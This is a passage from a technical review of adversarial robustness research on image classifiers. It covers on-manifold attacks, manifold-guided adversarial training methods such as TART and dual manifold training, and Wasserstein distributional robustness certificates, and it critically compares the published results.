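Suppose that images have only three grey pixels and that every real image is uniformly grey. The manifold is then the line on which all three values are equal, and its tangent vector is (1, 1, 1). An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.03 adds δ = (0.03, 0.03, −0.03). The formula gives the tangent part (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), which makes the whole image slightly brighter, and the normal part (0.02, 0.02, −0.04), a pattern that no real image contains. The tangent part accounts for one ninth of the squared length of δ, and the angle between δ and the manifold is about 71°. The last entry of the normal part has size 0.04, so part of an allowed perturbation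 can exceed the budget.

Yi and colleagues measured this angle for attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found an average of 74°. An angle this large may not mean that attacks tend to leave the manifold, because random directions also make large angles with a low-dimensional space. The autoencoder in their CIFAR-10 experiments has a 128-dimensional code, and a random direction in 3,072 dimensions makes an angle of about 78° with a 128-dimensional space. If they used the same autoencoder for this measurement, the attacks were slightly closer to the tangent space than random directions would be.

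### Attacking along the manifold

A latent attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta),\ y\big),\qquad z=\mathrm{enc}(x).$$

The attack runs as follows:

1. Encode the image to get z.
2. Decode z + ζ and compute the classification loss of the resulting image.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier and the decoder to get the gradient with respect to ζ.
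4. Take a step that raises the loss, clip every entry of ζ to between −η and η, and repeat from step 2.

The budget η limits only the change in the latent code. If one entry of the code controls an animal's pose, a small change to that entry can alter many pixels by far more than 8/255. Accuracy under a latent attack is therefore not directly comparable with accuracy under a pixel attack.

Mahler and colleagues create adversarial examples on the manifold without a decoder. They compute the gradient at the image, keep only the part tangent to the manifold, take a step, and project the result onto the nearest point on the manifold. They repeat this until the classifier makes a mistake.

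They tried the attack on computer-generated pictures of seven vehicle types. The classifier was trained on views from 10° to 30° above the horizontal. Starting from a pickup truck seen from 30°, the attack ended at a misclassified view from about 39°, so it found an ordinary failure on an unfamiliar viewing angle. They did not test whether training a classifier on such examples changes its accuracy.

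### Are on-manifold errors just generalisation errors?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argue in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that adversarial examples on the data manifold are generalization errors. They also argue that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and that resisting them need not conflict with accuracy on new data.

To test this, they built a dataset called FONTS, whose manifold they know exactly. It has 960,000 training images and 40,000 test images, each 28 × 28 pixels, showing the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random. Because the program is differentiable, it can serve as a perfect decoder. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces). For these, they had to learn a separate manifold for each class.

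They attacked FONTS images by changing each pixel by at most 0.3, using 40 steps and five random starts. For each of the 4,377 adversarial examples, they searched for the nearest point on the manifold, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The nearest point was almost always the original image, so the perturbations had left the manifold nearly at right angles.

This is good evidence that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but weaker evidence that attacks are biased toward directions away from it. With the letter and typeface fixed, the manifold has only six dimensions, so even a random perturbation would have, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along it.

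Latent attacks also succeeded, although on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find. Some attacks removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues require an on-manifold adversarial example to keep its true label, so its original class must still be the most probable under the true data distribution. Such an image could appear in a test set, so misclassifying it is a generalisation error by definition. But test error is an average, while an attack searches for the worst point nearby, so only experiments can show whether test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fall together.

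Stutz and colleagues trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of latent attacks fell together. The relation was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned manifold was less accurate.

More data hardly changed the success rate of pixel attacks on networks without adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that ordinary robustness is mostly independent of generalisation. A ceiling effect could also explain this result, since the success rate can't reveal much difference in robustness when an attack already fools a network on nearly every image. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) later found only 3.9% accuracy for an ordinary network on MNIST with the same attack budget. On CelebA, though,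 Stutz and colleagues also measured the average perturbation size, which is less prone to this problem, and reached the same conclusion.

Experiments by Stutz and colleagues support the claim that better generalisation doesn't make a given network less robust. Robustness still involved trade-offs. On FONTS, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. Combining pixel and latent adversarial training raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

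### Does standard adversarial training neglect the manifold?

Xiao and colleagues argue that on-manifold examples are strong attacks in their own right and that standard adversarial training ignores them. On CIFAR-10, they used a pixel budget of 8/255 and a latent budget of 0.1, with PGD for both attacks:

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
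| Pixel adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Latent adversarial | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Each kind of adversarial training gave little protection against the other kind of attack. Training on both protected against pixel attacks almost as well as pixel training alone. On MNIST, the combined model had about 96% accuracy under both attacks.

The latent attack has no pixel limit, so the 8.51% accuracy does not establish that on-manifold examples are the greater danger. Even the model trained against this attack kept only 26.66% accuracy. Some decoded images may no longer have shown their original class, or the generator may have reproduced the originals badly. Latent training also lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points, whereas Stutz and colleagues found that it improved generalisation. A poor generator for CIFAR-10 would explain both this drop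 and the 26.66%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore added an attack that stays on an approximate manifold and within an ℓ2 budget. For each class, they computed the directions in which its training images vary most and least, then restricted perturbations to one group or the other. With 500 directions, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 12% accuracy against perturbations along the directions of greatest variance and 22% against those along the directions of least variance, so moving along the data was the stronger attack at this budget. However, 500 is far more than the 13 to 26 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, so many of these perturbations must also leave the manifold.

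The results for an adversarially trained network are hard to interpret. With 1,000 directions, the paper reports 58.74% accuracy for attacks along the directions of least variance and 66.43% for attacks along the other group, yet it concludes that the second attack is stronger. The same network had 73.22% accuracy under an unrestricted attack. Restricting the directions cannot make the strongest possible attack stronger, so either the budgets differed or the unrestricted attack missed many adversarial examples.

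Xiao and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation of why attacks leave the data manifold. They model each class as a Gaussian and use the negative log-likelihood as the loss, so the loss is high where the density is low. Moving a distance s from the centre in a direction with variance λ raises the loss by s²/(2λ). If the variance is 1 along the manifold and 0.01 perpendicular to it, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 along the manifold and by 0.5 perpendicular to it. An attack with a fixed budget therefore raises the loss most by moving off the manifold.

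Training on these perturbations changes the variance that the model learns. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, they prove that the ratio of learned to true variance in each direction is

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{learned}}}{\lambda}=\frac12+\frac1{L\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac1{L\lambda}},$$

where L here is a constant that falls as the budget grows. For L = 100, the variance of 1 grows by only 2%, while the variance of 0.01 grows by a factor of 2.6. Pixel adversarial training thus mostly widens the cloud in directions where the data hardly vary. Latent training instead widens it along the manifold. However, a high loss in this model means only that a point is unlikely under its class, not that the classifier gets it wrong, so the result explains the direction of attacks better than their success.

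### Separate smoothing in tangent and normal directions

VAT penalises the change in prediction equally in every direction. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, point out that the neighbours of a CIFAR-10 image often belong to other classes, so a good classifier has to change its prediction within a ball that contains them. They replace VAT's penalty with one for the tangent directions and one for the normal directions:

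$$\ell+\alpha_1\max_{\substack{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon_1\\ r\in T_x}}D(r,x,\theta)+\alpha_2\max_{\substack{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon_2\\ r\perp T_x}}D(r,x,\theta).$$

T_x is the tangent space, ℓ is the loss on labelled examples and D is the KL divergence used in VAT. The full method adds a term that encourages confident predictions. Because the two radii are separate, the model can be smooth over longer distances in one kind of direction than in the other.

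Yu and colleagues write the tangent perturbation as r = Jη, where η is a small change in the code. VAT's quadratic approximation then becomes ½ηᵀJᵀHJη, which they maximise by power iteration over codes. Each round also solves a small linear system with JᵀJ to correct for the decoder stretching some directions more than others.

A normal perturbation is harder to find because it would have to be perpendicular to every tangent direction. The method only encourages it to be perpendicular to the worst tangent perturbation already found, so it can still have components along other tangent directions.

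These are their test errors on unchanged images, using the larger of their two networks without data augmentation:

| Penalty | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Tangent only | 5.62% | 13.87% |
| Normal only | 4.05% | 15.91% |
| Tangent and normal | 3.80% | 12.06% |

On CIFAR-10, each penalty alone did worse than VAT, but together they did better. With data augmentation, the combined method lowered the clean CIFAR-10 error from 10.55% to 8.85%. These experiments didn't test norm-bounded attacks, so they don't show whether the method makes models more or less robust.

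### Training on both kinds of example

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, applied both attacks to larger photographs. They trained a GAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, then replaced each photograph with the closest image that the generator could produce. All the resulting images lie exactly on the generator's manifold, which removes the estimation error from the experiment. Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the losses from a pixel attack and a latent attack:

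$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,g(w)+\delta,y)+\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}L(\theta,g(w+\zeta),y)\Big],$$

where g is the generator and w is the image's code. They used a pixel budget of 4/255, a latent budget of 0.02 and five attack steps for each in training. They tested with 50 steps:

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
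| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent adversarial | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Dual manifold | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Compared with pixel adversarial training, the dual method gained 4.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.0 point under PGD. The drop was 2.1 points when an image counted as misclassified if any of three pixel attacks fooled the model. All three attacks follow the gradient of the classification loss. Lin and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which had appeared only months earlier, so gradient masking could be hiding a larger drop. Xiao and colleagues report nearly identical ImageNet figures, but these seem to be copied rather than replicated.

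The dual model did better under attacks that neither model had seen in training. Accuracy rose from 19.8% to 31.8% under an attack that adds artificial fog, and from 42.0% to 51.4% under an ℓ2 attack. This may be the method's main benefit, since a real attacker doesn't have to stay within an ℓ∞ budget.

The dual model also trains on twice as many perturbed images per update. The comparison lacks a model trained on random latent changes, so some of the clean accuracy may come from the extra variety rather than the attack. However, Stutz and colleagues found that adversarially chosen rotations and shifts improved generalisation more than random ones.

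### Choosing examples by their tangent part

Yi and colleagues use the manifold only to decide which images to perturb. Their method, tangent direction guided adversarial training (TART), attacks every image in a batch with ordinary PGD and computes the length of each perturbation's component tangent to the manifold. It then trains on the perturbed versions of the half with the longest tangent components and the original versions of the other half. They argue that perturbations with large normal components distort the decision boundary and reduce clean accuracy.

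Before training starts, TART computes and stores the tangent space of every training image, so each pass through the data takes only 1.24 times as long as in standard adversarial training. These are the results at budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet:

| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 81.53% | 37.06% | 35.89% |
| CIFAR-10, TART | 83.47% | 37.72% | 36.58% |
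| Tiny ImageNet, standard | 49.94% | 26.50% | 25.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, TART | 53.19% | 26.56% | 25.11% |

TART raised clean accuracy by 1.9 and 3.3 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point. It has had the strongest test of the methods in this section.

It is less clear that the tangent space is responsible for the higher clean accuracy. Half of TART's training images are clean, which by itself usually raises clean accuracy. The experiments on photographs lack the natural control, which is to leave a random half of each batch clean. When Yi and colleagues perturbed 75% of the images instead of 50%, clean accuracy was only 82.14%, so the share of clean images matters.

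They did test the choice of images on simulated data, where they know the tangent space exactly. They placed a hemisphere in a space of 100 to 400 dimensions and compared TART with its reverse, which perturbs the images whose tangent parts are shortest. TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in every setting. In one setting with 100 dimensions and four classes, TART had 95.3% clean accuracy and 63.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 91.9% and 57.5% for the reverse.

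The theoretical argument for TART adds little. Yi and colleagues prove that the error rates on clean and adversarial examples differ by at most 4·TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance equals 1 whenever the distributions do not overlap, however close they are. If adversarial examples leave the manifold at all, the bound is therefore 4, which is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

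Because TART stores the tangent spaces, it also can't use random crops and flips, which would change both the image and its tangent space. Training without them lowers accuracy considerably. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues, which used such augmentation and a similar network, beats TART by 3.7 points on clean images and 7.5 under AutoAttack. TART improves on a weak baseline, but it isn't known whether it would improve on a well-tuned one.

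### How much depends on the estimate?

The main objection to all these methods, which the evidence largely supports, is that they can only be as good as their estimate of the manifold. Yu and colleagues tested their penalty on two concentric rings with 3,000 unlabelled points and six labelled ones. The error was 23.8% with VAT, 12.5% with a manifold learned by an autoencoder and 9.9% with the true manifold. It fell to zero when they combined the true manifold with the term that encourages confident predictions.

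Stutz and colleagues saw the same pattern with on-manifold training. It improved generalisation on FONTS with both the true and the learned manifold, helped less on EMNIST and had little effect on Fashion-MNIST. Lin and colleagues tested their models on the original photographs, which do not lie exactly on the generator's manifold. On these photographs, the dual method's gain in clean accuracy shrank from 4.7 points to 3.6, and its loss of accuracy under PGD grew from 1.0 point to 2.7.

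A generator that makes sharper images does not necessarily give a better estimate of the manifold for this purpose. Yu and colleagues found that a type of GAN made more detailed images than their autoencoder, but the autoencoder gave lower errors in all their experiments. They suspect that variety matters more than detail, because a generator with little variety misses some of the directions along the manifold.

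Moving along the manifold can change an image's label, even if the manifold is modeled perfectly. If the manifolds of two classes meet, a path can run from one class to the other through realistic images. Stutz and colleagues reduce this risk by learning a separate decoder for each class, but a decoder for the digit 5 can still produce something that looks like a 6. Lin and colleagues use one generator for all ten classes, so only the tight limit on the size of the latent perturbation keeps an image in its class. Human labels for the attacked images, like those Bartoldson and colleagues collected for pixel attacks, would show how often the attacks preserve the original label.

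Using known transformations removes the need to learn the manifold. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues recovered the improvement in generalisation by searching for the worst combination of shift, shear, scale and rotation. As with Suzuki and Sato's transformations, a person has to know which changes preserve the label, since turning a 6 upside down, for example, makes it a 9.

Stutz and colleagues expected on-manifold training to improve along with generative models. They have improved greatly, but the leading RobustBench entries use generative models only to supply extra training images. These images cover more of the manifold, and an ordinary pixel attack adds the off-manifold perturbations. Like on-manifold training, this approach needs the generator's images to be correctly labelled, but it does not assume that every small change to a latent code preserves the label.

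### Does feature scattering expand the manifold?

Zhang and Wang also argue that label-based attacks shrink the manifold, whereas feature scattering should spread the samples out. But the transport distance that their attack maximises does not measure how spread out the samples are, since turning two images' features in the same direction can raise it as much as moving them apart. The distance also compares logits, so it does not show whether the perturbed images are still near the data in pixel space.

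Xiao and colleagues made a more direct measurement by generating adversarial examples for a whole dataset and comparing their variance in every direction with that of the clean images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, examples made against a pixel-trained network had more variance than clean images in the directions where the data vary least. Examples made against a latent-trained network had more variance than clean images in the ten directions where the data vary most.

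By this measure, a label-based pixel attack already expands the data, but mainly in directions where real images hardly differ. Feature scattering confines its perturbations to the same kind of pixel ball, so it may do the same. Measuring the variance of its perturbed batches would show whether they spread along the data manifold or only away from it.

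## What can be guaranteed when the whole data distribution may shift?

Robust accuracy measured with attacks can fall when someone finds a better attack. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, instead prove a bound on the average loss that holds for every data distribution within a given optimal transport distance of the true one. The proof requires a smooth network and small to moderate shifts.

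### A ball of distributions

Let P₀ be the true distribution of labelled images z = (x, y), and let ℓ(θ; z) be the loss of a model with parameters θ. Sinha and colleagues want to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big],$$

where sup means the largest value, or infinity if there is no limit. W_c is the optimal transport distance with cost c. The distributions within ρ of P₀ form a Wasserstein ball, and the attacker may choose any of them. Moving an image from x₀ to x costs ½‖x − x₀‖₂², and changing its label costs infinity. (The experiments leave out the ½, which only changes the units.)

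A KL-divergence ball would be less useful here because, around a finite training set, it contains only distributions that put different weights on the same images. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over new images.

The radius ρ limits how far images move on average, so the attacker can move some further than others. Suppose that half of the images need an ℓ2 change of 0.3 to be misclassified and the other half need 0.6. A standard attack, which can move each image by up to 0.5, succeeds only on the first half. An attacker limited instead to an average squared distance of 0.25 (0.5 squared) can get every image misclassified, because that requires an average of only 0.225.

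### The dual problem

Searching over all distributions in the ball directly is impractical, so Sinha and colleagues use a dual problem in which the attacker has no fixed budget but pays a price γ for each unit of transport. The most that the attacker can gain from a sample z₀ is the surrogate loss

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

The duality theorem states that

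$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)]\Big\}.$$

The upper bound is the easier part of the theorem to prove. Each distribution in the ball can be reached by a transport plan with an average cost of at most ρ. If the plan moves z₀ to z, the definition of the surrogate gives ℓ(θ; z) ≤ φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γc(z, z₀). Averaging this inequality over the plan shows that the right side is an upper bound for any γ. It is harder to prove that the best γ makes the two sides equal, but a certificate needs only the upper bound.

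The surrogate involves one sample at a time, so the search over distributions becomes a separate search for each image. Sinha and colleagues fix γ rather than choosing ρ in advance, train on the average surrogate loss, and then compute how much transport the worst-case perturbations used.

### An example with one point

Suppose all the data lie at the single point 1, the loss is z²/2 and the cost is (z − 1)²/2. With γ = 2, the attacker maximises

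$$\frac{z^2}{2}-2\cdot\frac{(z-1)^2}{2}.$$

The derivative, z − 2(z − 1), is zero at z = 2. The loss there is 2 and the penalty for moving is 1, so the surrogate is 2 − 1 = 1. The move uses ½ unit of transport. For ρ = ½, the bound is therefore 2 × ½ + 1 = 2, which equals the loss at z = 2.

The same γ gives a valid but looser bound for other radii. With ρ = ⅛, the attacker can move the point only to 1.5, where the loss is 1.125, but γ = 2 gives a bound of 1.25. Setting γ = 3 lowers the bound to 1.125, which equals the loss.

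If γ = 1, the quadratic terms cancel and the attacker maximises z − ½, which has no upper limit. The surrogate is infinite when γ is 1 or smaller, because the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty for moving the sample.

### Why the loss must be smooth

In the example, the loss has a curvature of 1 and the penalty reduces it by γ, so the attacker's objective is concave, with a single peak, when γ > 1. The same argument works in many dimensions. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L times the distance moved, the objective is strongly concave for γ > L, and gradient ascent quickly finds its maximum. PGD has no such guarantee, because the loss inside a norm ball can have many peaks.

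Most image classifiers use ReLU activations, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. Their gradient jumps at zero, so no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard. They instead use exponential linear units (ELUs), which are smooth at zero.

Each training update then has three steps:

1. Draw a training sample z₀.
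2. Starting from z₀, use gradient ascent to raise ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀). The experiments use 15 steps.
3. Update the parameters with the gradient of the ordinary loss at the point reached.

Step 2 needs no projection because the penalty keeps the point near the original. If step 2 finds the exact maximum, step 3 follows the exact gradient of the surrogate, and training approaches a stationary point at about the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent. Stopping step 2 slightly early adds only a limited error. The method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is similar to PGD training.

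### The certificate and its error term

With n training samples z₁ to zₙ, the certificate is

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\varepsilon_n(t).$$

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the choice of training samples, for all θ, γ and ρ at once, so it also applies to parameters learned from those samples. We can compute its first two terms from the training set. They are tightest when ρ equals the average transport used by the worst-case perturbations, which was ½ in the example.

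The last term allows for the difference between the training set and the true distribution. For a model with m parameters,

$$\varepsilon_n(t)=b_1\sqrt{\frac{mM}{n}}+b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

where b₁ and b₂ are constants and M depends on the size of the loss and of the parameter space. With a million parameters and 50,000 images, √(m/n) is already about 4.5. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so the full certificate is probably useless for a network of ordinary size. Sinha and colleagues concede that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it from their plots.

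They also give a bound without this term. They apply the duality theorem to the test set itself, which bounds the average loss for every distribution within ρ of that set. This bound also covers an ordinary attack that moves each test image at a transport cost of at most ρ, but it doesn't apply to new images.

A bound on average loss also limits the error rate. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss after the shift is certified to be at most 0.1, the model misclassifies at most about 14% of the images.

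However, the certificate cannot show which ones. With 10,000 images and an average squared distance of 0.25, an attacker could use the whole budget on one image and move it a distance of 50. The longest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 55, so the attacker could turn that image into almost any other. Guaranteeing a single prediction requires a different kind of certificate.

### How well the method worked

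Sinha and colleagues first trained very small networks on points in a plane, where one class lies inside a ring and the other outside it. The learned boundary was nearly symmetric around the centre, as it should be, when the networks used ELUs, but lopsided when they used ReLUs with the same training method. Without its error term, the certificate nearly equalled the worst-case test loss near the level of robustness reached in training.

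The MNIST experiments used a small convolutional network with ELUs, and all the methods compared had at least 99% clean accuracy. Against small perturbations, the new method did as well as or better than PGD training, even under ℓ∞ attacks, although it uses an ℓ2 cost. Digits perturbed just enough to be misclassified often looked like the digit the network predicted.

Even in this experiment, the attacker's objective was strongly concave for only 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may have missed the maximum, which would make the computed bound too low. With half the penalty, more than 10% of the images lacked the guarantee, and the method did worse than standard adversarial training under large perturbations, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. Sinha and colleagues say that for large budgets their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

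Using an ℓ∞ cost would not solve this. The concavity argument fails because the squared ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel and so does not add curvature in every direction. The certificate therefore does not extend easily to the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 used in most CIFAR-10 comparisons.

Another experiment tested a change in the environment instead of an attack. Two versions of a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The robust version was trained with worst-case changes to the cart's state, and the ordinary version without them. The maximum was 400 steps. With a heavier pole, the ordinary version lasted 150 steps on average and the robust version 334. With stronger gravity, they lasted 190 and 399. These results are encouraging for moderate shifts, but the task has only a few variables.

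### Comparison with feature scattering

Sinha and colleagues use optimal transport to limit how far the attacker can move the data. Zhang and Wang's feature scattering instead maximises the transport distance between the clean and perturbed features.

| | Wasserstein training with fixed γ | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| Role of transport | Limits the attack | The attack maximises it |
| Where it measures distance | Input space | Logits |
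| Dependence on other images in the batch | None | Through the transport plan |
| Labels in the attack | Yes, through the loss | No |
| Objective of attack and training | The same | Different |
| Certificate | On average loss, if the loss is smooth and γ large | None |

Like feature scattering, Wasserstein training allows the transport plan to match a perturbed image with another clean image. At the worst-case distribution, however, the optimal plan matches every perturbed image with its own original. Changing the matching leaves the average loss unchanged, so if another matching had a smaller transport penalty, the average loss minus the penalty would exceed the average surrogate loss, which is already the maximum of that difference.

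Wasserstein training can give a certificate because its attack maximises the loss minus a penalty, whereas the attack in feature scattering has a different objective. The guarantee comes from the smoothness of the network, not from any relation between the training images.

### A penalty that depends on the batch

Bui, Le and colleagues try to make this approach competitive with standard adversarial training in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (2022). The original method performed poorly in their experiments. They also cite earlier work in which it was less robust than PGD training on MNIST, so the good results of Sinha and colleagues may depend on the small perturbations they used.

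The original loss depends only on the perturbed image, but methods such as TRADES compare the clean and perturbed versions of an image. Bui and colleagues therefore give the attacker two copies of each image and impose an infinite penalty for changing one of them. The loss can then include the KL divergence between the predictions for the two copies.

They prove that standard PGD training and TRADES are special cases. Let the cost of a move be its distance if this is at most ε, and infinite otherwise. No image can then leave the ε-ball around it, so the average distance is also at most ε and the average budget adds no further restriction. The attacker should therefore look for the worst point in each ball, as in the standard methods.

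To get a new method, they replace the infinite cost with a steep but finite one, a change that *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) describes as relaxing the hard ball to a soft penalty. The attack takes signed gradient steps, each followed by a pull back towards the original image. A price λ, which plays the role of γ, sets the strength of this pull. After each batch of N images, the algorithm updates it by

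$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\lambda-\eta_\lambda\Big(\varepsilon-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat c(x'_i,x_i)\Big),$$

where x′ᵢ is the perturbed version of image xᵢ, ĉ is the softened cost and η_λ is a step size. If the images have moved less than ε on average, the price falls and the next perturbations can go further.

Bui and colleagues argue that this lets the attack use global information about the data. The link between images is much weaker than in feature scattering, because they influence each other only through the single number λ, and only from the next batch onwards. In an experiment with synthetic data, λ also converged to zero from every starting value, and when λ is zero, both the penalty and the link disappear.

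These are their CIFAR-10 results on the full test set with a wide residual network. The third method, adversarial weight perturbation, also perturbs the model's parameters during training.

| Base method | Clean, standard | Clean, learned price | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, learned price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.93% | 84.60% | 52.12% | 52.98% |
| TRADES | 85.70% | 84.93% | 53.82% | 54.45% |
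| Weight perturbation | 85.57% | 85.51% | 53.91% | 54.40% |

The learned price raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 0.9 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy. These gains are small, but feature scattering's gains did not appear under AutoAttack. Under an ℓ2 version of the CW attack, the learned price raised accuracy by 1.5 to 6.5 points.

Part of the improvement comes from larger perturbations during training. By the end, 78% of the pixel changes were slightly above the nominal budget of 0.031, and the largest change averaged 0.034. To test this effect, Bui and colleagues raised the budget of PGD training to 0.034 on a smaller network. Accuracy under PGD attack rose from 46.0% to 46.7%, compared with 48.9% for the learned penalty on perturbation size. The larger budget explains only about a quarter of that gain. They report this comparison only for PGD attacks.

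The same caution applies to their MNIST results. At a test budget of 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 0.6% for TRADES and 94.5% for the version with a learned penalty on perturbations. They trained both for a nominal budget of 0.3, but the learned penalty allows perturbations beyond it. A similar budget mismatch inflated Voronoi training's advantage on MNIST.

The method also lacks the certificate. It does not make the attacker's problem concave, so its gradient steps may miss the worst perturbation, as PGD's can.

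### GLOT-DR

*Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Le and colleagues, 2022) adds a direct comparison between batches. Its method, GLOT-DR, has a local part that stabilizes the model's predictions around each image and a global part that brings whole groups of images closer together.

For the local part, they make several copies of each image, hold one fixed and let the others move within a ball of radius ε. They also add an entropy term, which favours spreading the perturbations out over choosing only the worst one. The solution is then a probability density over the ball,

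$$q(x'\,|\,x,y)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big\{\lambda\,[\alpha\,s(x,x')+\ell(x',y)]\big\},$$

where s is a symmetric form of the KL divergence between the predictions for x and x′, and α is its weight. Perturbations that change the prediction more or have a higher loss are more likely. As λ grows, the density concentrates on the worst perturbation. The algorithm draws several perturbed copies from this density for each image.

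In adversarial training, the global part of GLOT-DR is the optimal transport distance between the clean and perturbed batches, measured on their features and predictions. Training reduces this distance, as in the Sinkhorn adversarial training of Bouniot and colleagues. Unlike that method, GLOT-DR is meant to match a perturbed image only with clean images of the same class. But the published formula multiplies the distance between two images by 1 if their labels agree and by 0 if they differ, so matching a cat with a ship would add nothing to the total. The intended formula presumably rules out such matches.

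Phan and colleagues tested a small residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD-200 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.36% | 52.21% | 49.00% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 53.11% | 49.77% |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 83.45% | 51.37% | 48.80% |
| GLOT-DR | 84.13% | 53.18% | 49.94% |

GLOT-DR was about as accurate as TRADES under attack and 2.5 points more accurate on clean images. It was also more accurate than PGD training, by 0.8 points on clean images and 0.9 points under AutoAttack. The table also includes an AutoAttack test of Sinkhorn adversarial training, which the original work lacked. In that test, Sinkhorn adversarial training was no more robust than PGD training.

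The gains were larger for shifts without an attacker. Phan and colleagues trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which contains artificially corrupted versions of the test images. Average accuracy was 71.0% with ordinary training, 72.8% with adversarial training, 80.5% with the best earlier method in their comparison and 83.7% with GLOT-DR.

They also tested the global and local parts of GLOT-DR separately in domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled photographs of office objects and must recognise the same kinds of object in photographs from another source. Accuracy was 84.3% with the global part alone, 85.4% with the local part alone and 87.8% with both. The global part therefore seems to help when two collections of images actually differ. These are all test results, however, and GLOT-DR provides no certificate for such shifts.

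### Attacks with a shared budget

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier work mainly for training models against shifts of the whole distribution but testing them with attacks that give every image the same budget. An attacker with a budget shared across images is strictly stronger, as the example with distances of 0.3 and 0.6 illustrates.

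Bai and colleagues avoid the dual problem by approximating the worst-case loss for small shifts. Let δ be the largest root-mean-square ℓ2 distance that the images may move. The worst-case average loss V(δ) is then

$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+o(\delta),\qquad \Upsilon=\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2^2},$$

where o(δ) is an error that shrinks faster than δ. The best attack moves each image along its gradient by δ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂/Υ, so images with a steeper loss move further.

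Suppose two images have gradients of length 3 and 1. Then Υ is √5, or about 2.24, and the images move by 1.34δ and 0.45δ. Their average loss rises by about 2.24δ, compared with 2δ if both move by δ. The shared budget makes the second image's perturbation depend on the first image, but again only through the single number Υ.

For attacks with several steps, Bai and colleagues also modify the ratio loss from AutoAttack so that it is zero for images the model already gets wrong, because changing those images would waste part of the attacker's shared budget. They found that this made the attack stronger. If the limit applies to the largest movement instead of the average, their method reduces to FGSM and PGD.

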